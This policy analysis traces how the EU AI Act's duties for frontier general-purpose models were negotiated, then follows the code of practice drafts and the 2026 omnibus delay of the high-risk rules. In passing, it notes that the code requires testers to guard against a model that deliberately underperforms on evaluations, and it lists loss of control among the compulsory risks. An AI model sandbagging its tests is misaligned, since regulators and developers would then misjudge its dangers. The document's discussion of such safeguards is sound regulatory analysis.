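| Outside testing and audits | Vetted testers and independent auditors | None required | None required | Adversarial testing, but no vetted outsiders or regular audits |
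| Open-source models | No exemption | Not mentioned | Governments asked whether they would accept an exemption | Largely exempt unless they pose systemic risk |
| Codes | Voluntary help with assessing risks | Replace legal duties | Way to show compliance | Way to show compliance |

The deal kept the two-tier structure that the three governments had rejected. The lower tier became Article 53 and the upper tier became Article 55. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the upper tier's duties in the deal included reporting on energy use.

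The deal set the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The presidency's figure had been ten times as high. A model with 100 billion parameters would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the presidency's figure, compared with about 17 trillion under the deal. Even so, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model above the lower threshold in early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4.

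*Open-source models.* The deal freed their developers from most of the lower-tier duties, but not from the upper tier.

Industry, scientists, civil society and the Commission would write codes of practice together. The joint paper had proposed such codes as a substitute for the law, but they became a way to comply with it.

### Which concessions came from the champions argument?

The loss of vetted outside testers and independent auditors is the easiest change to trace. Both measures were in the October plan, but after the three governments revolted, they were missing from the draft of 28 November. The timing is strong evidence that the revolt caused their removal. It is weaker evidence that the champions had asked for it, because one of them, Aleph Alpha, had publicly endorsed both measures for closed models a month earlier.

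The October plan already included a voluntary code to help developers assess systemic risks. The joint paper proposed codes in place of the law, and the presidency compromised by making them the normal way to comply with the law. A footnote in the November draft also proposed a recital on model cards, the three governments' preferred instrument. The argument for European champions therefore probably explains why so much of the detail moved from the Act into a code.

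Hopes for European champions don't explain the threshold. The final number was stricter than the one the presidency proposed, and the Act included an upper tier, which the joint paper had opposed.

The open-source exemption is the hardest change to attribute. Parliament had exempted open-source AI components in June, but its Article 28b still applied to foundation models under open licences. The statement that Aleph Alpha signed included lighter duties for open models, which also suited Mistral because it was giving its models away. But the Mozilla Foundation, which develops open-source software and has no European champion to protect, also proposed targeted exceptions for small companies and non-profit researchers. The presidency's draft presents the exemption to governments as something they might accept, which suggests that at least some of the pressure for it came from outside the Council.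 Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) describes the final text as a mix of the Council's and Parliament's positions.

American companies also wanted softer rules. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon, led 15 trade associations in asking for rules on high-risk applications and not on "the underlying technology as such", nearly the same wording as the joint paper. DigitalEurope (2023), another industry association, objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) blamed large technology companies for undermining the Act, though by March 2024 the group thought the two European start-ups had been decisive.

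The later judgement seems right. Large American companies had lobbied hard since the summer, yet Reuters' sources said the talks had gone smoothly until the ministers met in Rome. The same argument became much more powerful once it was associated with a French or German company.

The champions argument had less effect after December. On 11 December, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", Brussels Signal reports. France and Germany continued to seek relief for their companies, but Germany gave way on 30 January 2024. France, the last holdout, followed after obtaining what an EU diplomat called strict conditions on protecting business secrets and reducing paperwork, according to Foo at Reuters. All the member states approved the text on 2 February, with few last-minute changes, a source told Agence Europe (*AI Act, Member States give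 green light to political agreement*).

Mensch then called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said the current version was fine. Either the concessions had removed the danger to their companies or it had never been as great as O suggested. Three days after the deal, Mistral announced that it had raised $415 million from investors.

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

On 26 February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio* reports that Microsoft invested $16.3 million (about €15 million), agreed to distribute the new Mistral Large model through its Azure cloud service, and let Mistral use Azure's computers. Mistral Large was a closed model, although Mistral had benefited from arguments about openness as well as sovereignty.

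Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act were furious. In a Reuters story carried by RTÉ, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the law had almost collapsed for the sake of "European champions" and that "European regulators have been played". Alexandra Geese, a German Green, called for an investigation. Green members asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Fortune's *Microsoft’s tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024) reports that the Commission also said it would look at the two companies' partnership under competition law.

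Mistral and Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters. The French government denied having known about the partnership, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's partnership with Mistral raises lobbying concerns in the EU*. The closest Mistral came to a defence was in the investor Elad Gil's *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, where Mensch said the company reached large customers through cloud providers because those providers partly control the market.

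The suspicion gained some support in June 2024. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, reported that Microsoft's president had described "some months of work" on the investment, which meant the talks overlapped with Mistral's campaign for looser rules.

An overlap does not show that Microsoft directed the campaign, and Mistral had its own reasons to want fewer duties. The investment was also small, about 4% of what Mistral had raised in December from a group that already included the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Salesforce. Legislators could have seen then that American money was helping to build the European champion. The distribution and computing terms hurt the sovereignty case more than the investment did, because they made Mistral rely on the kind of American supplier it had promised to free Europe from.

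## Which safety duties survived the negotiation of the code of practice?

The December 2023 compromise left most of the detail about frontier models to a code of practice, which gave everyone who had fought over the AI Act a second chance to shape the duties. The drafters restored external testing before release, which had disappeared from the Act after France, Germany and Italy objected. They also set strict deadlines for reporting incidents. Most of their concessions concerned openness, meaning what companies publish about their models and how far they protect whistleblowers.

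### Who wrote the code

The AI Office at first planned to draft the code behind closed doors, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under public and political pressure, it opened the process and put thirteen independent experts in charge. Three of the four working groups wrote the rules for models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned of catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. The fourth group handled transparency and copyright.

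About 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% came from industry, and only 4% represented companies that make general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 written submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

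Unlike most other participants, model makers had a series of workshops where they could discuss with the chairs and the AI Office whether each measure was practical. CSIS predicted that the frank conversations would happen in these workshops and that the other groups might matter less. Member states also had their own meetings with the chairs, through the AI Board.

Everyone else relied mainly on large working-group meetings and a survey. The form for the first draft of the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) allowed one response per organisation, due two weeks after the draft appeared. Respondents had 2,000 characters for each answer on copyright but only 500, about 80 words, for each answer on systemic risk. They could attach longer documents, but this didn't let them answer follow-up questions. When the third draft came out, with only one round of drafting left,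 the European Commission announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models.

### What changed from draft to draft

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the part on systemic risk on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

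| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Five | Narrower range than before | Four |
| Outside evaluation before release | Proposed, with details open | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless a comparable model is already safe or no evaluator can be found |
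| Incident reports | Required, but "serious incident" unclear | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Security of model weights | No named level | RAND's level SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | Company sets a goal, above a defined minimum |
| Publication | Safety frameworks and model reports | The same, with more redactions | Information needed to assess and reduce risk | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
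| Protection of whistleblowers | Internal protections and a link to the AI Office | Detailed commitment | Promise not to retaliate | An example of good practice |
| Relief for smaller firms | General principle | Small and medium-sized firms | Small and medium-sized firms and start-ups | Extended to small mid-caps |

Outside evaluation was the most contested duty. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported the original proposal. According to the chairs' notes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, model makers said that there were still too few qualified evaluators and feared that the measure would in effect require them to get a licence before release. Others wanted it to be stricter. The chairs' compromise allowed a company to skip outside assessment if it had the expertise to assess the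 model itself and could show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.

The third draft made outside assessment the default again. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed this because companies would find it harder to excuse themselves from assessment. Technology industry bodies called the assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In a position statement that month, the Berlin think tank interface (2025) called the question "fiercely contested".

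Despite industry objections, the final chapter requires qualified evaluators who are independent of the company to test the model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. The company must know that older model in detail, so it will usually be one of its own. The second applies when a company has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company picks the evaluators, whereas the 2023 plan for the Act would have had the AI Office vet them. The final chapter also omits the regular independent audits in that plan.

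Incident reporting became stricter with little resistance. The chairs noted that respondents liked the measure and mainly wanted it clarified. A signatory now has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must keep the records for five years, up from one year in the second draft.

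The list of risks shrank from six to four. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the first draft's six were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated research part of loss of control. Discrimination later came off the compulsory list. Companies must still look for further systemic risks, with discrimination and privacy among the examples to consider, but they can conclude that their model poses none. Discrimination probably came off the list because the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model can also reject job applicants because of their ethnicity.

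Respondents to the first draft asked for more concrete terms on the *security of model weights* (a model's trained parameters). The chairs chose SL3, a level on a scale by the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The final chapter no longer requires SL3 by name. Each company sets its own security goal, which must at least cover insiders and an outside group equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, so the minimum may have changed little. The goal must also cover any other attackers the company expects, but the company decides whether to expect a foreign intelligence service.

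The final chapter also exempts any model that is less capable than an open-weight one from security duties. The exemption makes some sense, because a thief would gain nothing that is not already free to download, but it also means that a developer far enough behind the frontier has no such duties under this part of the code.

The duty to publish model reports is the clearest case of model makers getting a duty weakened. They told the chairs that publication was too much work and went beyond the Act. The second draft let them remove sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do society little good. By the final version, they only had to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Respondents also persuaded the chairs to drop a rule, separate from publication, that the report sent to the AI Office had to match the one used inside the company.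 They argued, reasonably, that the rule would lead lawyers to start controlling which risks employees could study.

The negotiation weakened whistleblower protection the most. It began as a full commitment, became a promise not to retaliate, and ended up as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". Soder and Prović (2025) point out in *From Code to Compliance* that the final text otherwise refers only to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. Most frontier developers have their staff there.

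The third draft also removed every numerical target, such as one that 80% of evaluations for the highest risk tier should be state of the art. Such targets are easy to check but also easy to game, so losing them probably matters less than it seems.

### How a signatory decides whether a model is safe enough

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it will manage systemic risk. For each risk the company defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions. Before releasing a model, the company then goes through the following steps:

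1. *Identify the risks.* The four compulsory ones are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The company adds any others it finds and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. *Analyse each risk.* The company gathers outside evidence, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. For most risks, 20 business days is enough time. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
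3. *Compare the result with the tiers.* The company adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail, and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. *Act on the decision.* If a risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. *Report to the AI Office.* The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

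Suppose a company has three tiers for cyber offence. A model in the first can explain known attacks, one in the second can find new flaws in ordinary software, and one in the third can break into a well-defended network without human help. Tests put a new model near the top of the second tier. Users might later give it better tools, so the company may have to allow a safety margin and treat it as a third-tier model. The company would then need the third-tier safeguards and, before releasing the model, would have to test whether attackers can get around them.

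The weak point is that each company defines its own tiers. The second draft would have had companies define them on a common scale where possible and follow any guidance from the AI Office on how much risk was too much. The final chapter only requires a company to describe and justify its choice, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions. The chairs' reason for flexibility, given in the second draft, was that a fixed set of safeguards could become outdated or even do harm. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular safeguards, but it is a weaker argument against a common measure of danger.

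The AI Office receives the report when the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends a shorter version first, but it does not approve the release. A company may also redact parts of the report if national security laws that apply to it require this. US law can therefore limit what an American developer shows the European regulator. People who see sovereignty as legal authority over foreign firms have reason to object to that exception.

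### What the chairs said they were trying to do

In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world and said writing it had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They had designed it for about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models, and warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, or to give companies a quick and reliable way to show that a model above it was not at the frontier. Soder and Prović contrast the 5 to 15 companies with the 33 models already above the threshold. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because one company can have several models.

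Most of the statement covers problems the code could not fix. The chairs asked for a review about every two years, a reporting channel for whistleblowers at the AI Office, and 100 staff in its AI safety unit, which had 36 in August 2026. They also wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments, because its staff were always meeting urgent deadlines.

The chairs did not present the code as a tool of digital sovereignty. None of the seven drafting principles in the second and third drafts mentions sovereignty or European industry. The chairs pointed out that evaluators did not have to be based in the EU, and hoped that governments would recognise one another's assessments. A drafter who cared mainly about independence from the United States would probably have reserved evaluation for Europeans. Soder and Prović likewise see the code more as a way to give legal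 weight to principles that governments and companies had already agreed on internationally than as a way to export European rules.

### The arguments over the code

American companies and officials mainly complained of overreach. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. That July, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Soder and Prović note that the mission of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

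The overreach argument has some force. Parliament and the Council chose to write "assess and mitigate" without saying how, and thirteen unelected experts should not turn that into duties that legislators had considered and left out, such as outside testing. But signing the code is voluntary, and the chairs replied that their rules fitted recital 114 of the Act, which concerns risk assessment throughout a model's life.

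European companies talked more about competitiveness and aimed much of their criticism at the Act's timetable. Mistral joined a business campaign to delay the law a week before the final code appeared. The chairs partly accepted the companies' argument most relevant to the code, that small developers face a heavier burden. Smaller firms can send the AI Office less detailed reports, make one person responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

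Others, like Farrell, thought strict rules would help European business. The think tank interface argued that outside assessments would give European innovators assurance about the models they use.

Researchers worried about catastrophic risk argued that regulators may act too late if they wait for proof that a model can help someone build a weapon. The final chapter reflects this view. It invokes the precautionary principle where scientific evidence is incomplete and requires assessment of loss of control, which the Spanish presidency's 2023 plan for the Act had barely mentioned.

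Civil society groups cared more than the researchers about fundamental rights, and the code's protections for those rights weakened during the negotiation. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft and that the range of risks had narrowed. Civil society groups and researchers had supported many of the same measures, especially outside evaluation, but the resulting compulsory list suited the researchers much better.

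### Did privileged access weaken the text?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also investigated the lobbying over the Act, complained in April 2025 that the separate workshops had helped large technology companies weaken the code. But model makers have to carry out the measures, and they know things about testing and security that outsiders do not, so CSIS expected the drafters to take their feedback very seriously. The chairs said they had drawn on comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. Soder and Prović add that Europe's usual standards bodies allow little public input and sometimes charge fees that keep smaller groups out, although they warn that including many people can end up being just for show.

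The drafts partly support the complaint. According to the chairs' notes, input from model makers led to looser publication rules and a clarification that companies owed their reports at release, not before. But the same companies opposed mandatory outside evaluation, which became stricter after the second draft. The workshops may have mattered most for subjects that few outsiders followed closely, such as the timing of a report. It is impossible to tell how much the workshops added, since the companies could have made the same points in writing.

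The notes refer to "providers" without separating American companies from European ones, so they cannot show whether Mistral asked for anything that Google or OpenAI did not.

### Who signed, and what Mistral's signature shows

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the European developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

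xAI, at least, found the safety duties easier to accept than the rest of the code. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

Mistral signed the code within a week of its publication. Its co-founder Cédric O had said in 2023 that the Act could kill the company, yet Mistral volunteered for the most detailed version of the Act's duties. If those duties really threatened a European champion's survival, Mistral would have had good reason to join Meta in refusing to sign.

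However, Mistral's signature is weak evidence against crowding out. A company that had successfully lobbied for a lighter text would also sign it, and Mistral could not avoid the duties altogether. Mistral also sells to governments and large companies, which may prefer a supplier that has signed. Aleph Alpha's signature is even weaker evidence, because the company had no publicly known model above the threshold in mid-2025.

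Changes that particularly suited a European champion would be more telling, and the final chapter contains two. The security exemption helps developers whose models are less capable than the best open-weight ones. The relief for smaller firms now extends to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. A fast-growing start-up would value that extension more than OpenAI would. But both provisions have ordinary explanations. Stealing a model is pointless when a better one is free to download, and the Commission was introducing the mid-cap category across EU law at the time. The cut in publication duties, by contrast, helped every developer, and most of those affected were American.

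Outside evaluation is the hardest duty to reconcile with the crowding-out claim. It costs a small developer proportionately more than a large one, and it disappeared from the Act when governments were defending their national champions. It returned in the code and became harder to avoid between December 2024 and July 2025.

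## Did the drive to simplify EU law weaken the duties on frontier models?

A week before the code of practice appeared, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked the Commission to postpone the duties the code describes. Their request was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law, which led to the AI omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the AI Act. The omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI by a year or more, but it left the duties on frontier models almost unchanged.

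### The argument that regulation causes dependence

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, supplied the campaign's main argument in his competitiveness report of September 2024. He argued that only large companies, many of them from outside the EU, can easily afford to comply with complicated laws. *Draghi's report signal a less safety-focused European Union*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his warning that young technology companies "may choose not to operate in the EU at all". Europeans would then have to buy from the foreign companies that remain, so even a safety rule aimed at American developers could leave Europe more dependent on them.

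Draghi gave the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models as one example of the EU dictating business practices in advance to avoid possible harm later (quoted in Collison, *Draghi on Europe*). The example doesn't fit the argument very well, because a threshold spares every company that has not trained a very large model, and in 2024 that meant nearly all European start-ups.

Draghi's complaint about overlapping laws is stronger, because a company cannot escape the overlap by staying small. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the aims of the AI Act and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but thought that their complexity and inconsistencies could hold back European AI. He was blunter when he presented the report, saying "We are killing our companies" (ANSA, 2024). Regulation was only part of his explanation.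 He also said that Mistral and Aleph Alpha needed so much investment that they had to look for it abroad (ANSA, 2024). Electricity in Europe can also cost two to three times as much as in the United States (Fortune, 2026).

Others wanted to go much further. *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, said the best option was to repeal the AI Act and start again with narrow rules for each sector, but conceded that this was politically impossible. Draghi himself asked for less, but Euronews reports that the pause he called for in a September 2025 speech was for the high-risk rules, not the threshold he had criticised a year earlier.

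The Commission had already announced, in February 2025, that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive. The directive would have let courts hearing compensation claims order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. That same month the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive" EU regulation, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The timing suggests that US pressure may have contributed, but the proposal was already more than two years old and still far from adoption.

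The loss was indirect for frontier models. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a financial reason to prevent it, whatever the regulator does. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

### "Stop the clock"

On 3 July 2025, the chief executives of nearly 50 European companies published an open letter called "Stop the Clock". They asked for a two-year delay to the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and to the rules on general-purpose models, due in August 2025. The signatories belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 companies, according to Silicon Canals.

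RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* prints the full list. It includes the model developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but also Airbus, Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Most of these companies use AI that others have developed. The companies accepted the Act's principles but complained that unclear and overlapping rules endangered both "the development of European champions" and the use of AI across industry.

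They also complained that the Commission expected companies to follow rules for which guidance did not yet exist. The code of practice solved much of that problem for general-purpose models a week later, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission did not agree to a general grace period. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned.

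### The Berlin summit

France and Germany soon joined the campaign and linked it to sovereignty. In late August, President Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, rejected foreign interference in Europe's digital policy. They were resisting American pressure to loosen digital rules, but their governments also planned to loosen some themselves. The two governments promised a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*.

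The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty took place in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission proposed the omnibus. The Berlin Declaration defined sovereignty mainly as freedom of choice, but the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* says that for Germany, digital sovereignty also "means removing bureaucratic hurdles" and creating practical rules that promote innovation. Under this definition, deregulation is part of sovereignty, so a minister who cuts a rule doesn't have to trade one off against the other.

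France and Germany's note to the other governments, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (Council of the European Union, 2025), lists simpler regulation and stronger European capabilities in frontier AI among the summit's commitments. The list also covers cybersecurity and sensitive data, but not the safety of frontier models.

*12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the French and German digital ministers backed a one-year delay to the high-risk rules at the summit. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) gives their reasons. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister, said that the United States and China were leading the race and that Europe could not risk holding back its companies. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, wanted to build products first and then look hard at whether they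 were safe. For a frontier model, that would reverse the order in the code of practice, which requires an assessment before release. But neither minister asked for a delay to the frontier duties.

The summit probably did not cause the delay. The Commission had been working on the omnibus for months, and a leaked draft already contained the new date of December 2027. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that Sweden and Czechia had also long wanted more time. The summit mattered more as a display of support, since the EU's two largest countries publicly backed the proposal the day before it appeared.

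### What the omnibus changed

Negotiators hoped to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed about AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first rules for high-risk AI systems would have applied.

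| | Old start date | New start date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Shorter registration form; simpler paperwork for small mid-caps |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Machinery moves largely to its own safety law |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity |
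| Models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None to the 10^25 threshold or the four extra duties |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Sole supervisor of more systems, with detailed powers to inspect and fine |

The change for general-purpose models is small. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice through a formal legal act that made the code valid throughout the EU. Now the Commission only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. This removes one way of giving the code more legal weight, but the Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Models on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

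The AI Office gained more power than it lost. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and banking. The Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, order it to preserve data and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The right of entry applies only within the EU, so it is of limited use against a developer whose engineers work in San Francisco.

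The legislators also amended the Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and can also cover a general image generator if it lacks reasonable safeguards against such use.

### Did this spare what matters for catastrophic risk?

The outcome looks fairly good for someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk. The duties that deal with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control stayed in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on time. The chief executives had asked for two delays and got one, which covers systems such as software for sorting job applications. Such software can do serious harm if it is biased, but it does not pose a catastrophic risk.

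European developers did not get special treatment on the frontier duties either. The omnibus caps fines for small mid-caps that break the high-risk rules at the lower of two possible maximums. The separate fines for makers of general-purpose models have no such lower cap. Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban* (2026) presents the result as giving companies practical help while keeping the Act's main provisions.

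Some critics think the omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU merely gave itself more time.

The opposing case rests on the fact that a model's danger depends partly on where people use it. The high-risk rules require human oversight and protection against cyberattacks for AI safety components in critical infrastructure. Until December 2027, an operator can connect a very capable model to such infrastructure without meeting those requirements, although other safety laws still apply. Article 55 cannot fully make up for this, because the model's developer may not know how the operator has set up the system.

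For some systems, the delay will also last beyond the new dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without complying. The original Act contained this exemption, but the omnibus gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

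The delay may also discourage companies from preparing early for future deadlines, since those that did so for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved. Members of Parliament who spoke to Armangau and Genovese feared opening a "pandora's box", and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced that a review of the EU's digital rules would lead to another round of simplification. Missing standards, the reason for the first delay, could be used to justify another. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that by October the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models.

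The argument about signals is weaker for the frontier duties than for the rest of the Act. Those duties already apply, the code sets out how to meet them, and by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission probably would not have done that if it had taken the omnibus as an instruction to ease enforcement.

The AI Office's workload is a more immediate problem. The omnibus entitles the Office to adequate resources, but only through the normal budget process, so it guarantees no particular sum. The Office also has to supervise many more products, and when a national authority reports a suspected breach, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. It has no comparable deadline for examining a frontier developer's safety report. In a small office, work with a deadline tends to come first, so the new powers could take staff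 away from frontier models.

### Who lobbied for the omnibus?

The most detailed account of the lobbying is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). The two campaign groups compared the Commission's proposals on AI and data protection with what technology companies and their associations had requested. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) summarises the result as a close match on seven of eight major changes. Three of the eight concerned the AI Act:

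- *The delay.* DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least 12 months after the standards appeared. Meta wanted a pause for the whole Act.
- *Registration.* A company that decides its system is not high-risk, although it operates in a sensitive area such as hiring, must enter it in a public database. Industry associations wanted to end this duty, and the Commission proposed to do so.
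- *Sensitive data.* Google asked for permission to use data on matters such as ethnicity or health to detect bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models, not only in high-risk systems.

The industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to the two groups. They also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the current Parliament, compared with one in the previous term.

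The comparison shows that large technology companies liked the proposals, but it is weaker evidence that the companies caused them. It starts from the changes the Commission made, so it leaves out the requests the Commission ignored. Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and several governments also wanted the delay. Parliament and the Council then cut back some of what the Commission had offered the companies. They kept the registration duty, with a shorter form, and allowed the wider use of sensitive data only where it is strictly necessary to find or correct bias. The pause Meta wanted, which would have suspended the frontier duties, was not adopted.

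The Commission argued in its defence that simpler rules would save billions of euros, particularly for smaller companies that struggle to comply, and that the high-risk rules could not work without standards. The facts support the second point. Marcelin reports that Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. If the original date had stood, companies would have had to meet the requirements without an agreed way to show that they had.

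But missing standards don't explain why the Commission wanted to abolish registration. Three NGOs wrote to Virkkunen that the plans went "far beyond mere simplification". The digital rights case is strongest on registration, because a person rejected for a job by an algorithm cannot easily challenge a system that nobody outside the company knows about. Digital rights groups can take little comfort from the survival of the frontier duties, since the people they defend mostly rely on the rules that the EU delayed.

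### Sovereignty, competitiveness or American pressure?

American pressure poorly explains what the legislators changed. *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued that the proposals served the US administration's interests, and American companies do benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules. But the administration had more reason to want relief from the duties on frontier models, and the legislators kept those duties and gave the AI Office new powers over American developers' products.

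Competitiveness explains the omnibus better than digital sovereignty does. The legislators delayed the rules that burden many European companies and kept the ones that burden few. The EU was also loosening rules unrelated to digital sovereignty. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) places the omnibus alongside cuts to environmental protection and corporate governance. In the text of the omnibus, the legislators justify the changes by citing delayed standards, compliance costs and competitiveness, and do not mention sovereignty.

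The frontier duties may have been safer simply because they were already in force, but the omnibus did weaken another rule in force, one that burdened a great many European employers. Since February 2025, companies that make or use AI had been required to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The omnibus reduced this to a duty to support staff in learning about it. The compliance guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore not quite right in claiming that the omnibus rolled back nothing that already applied.

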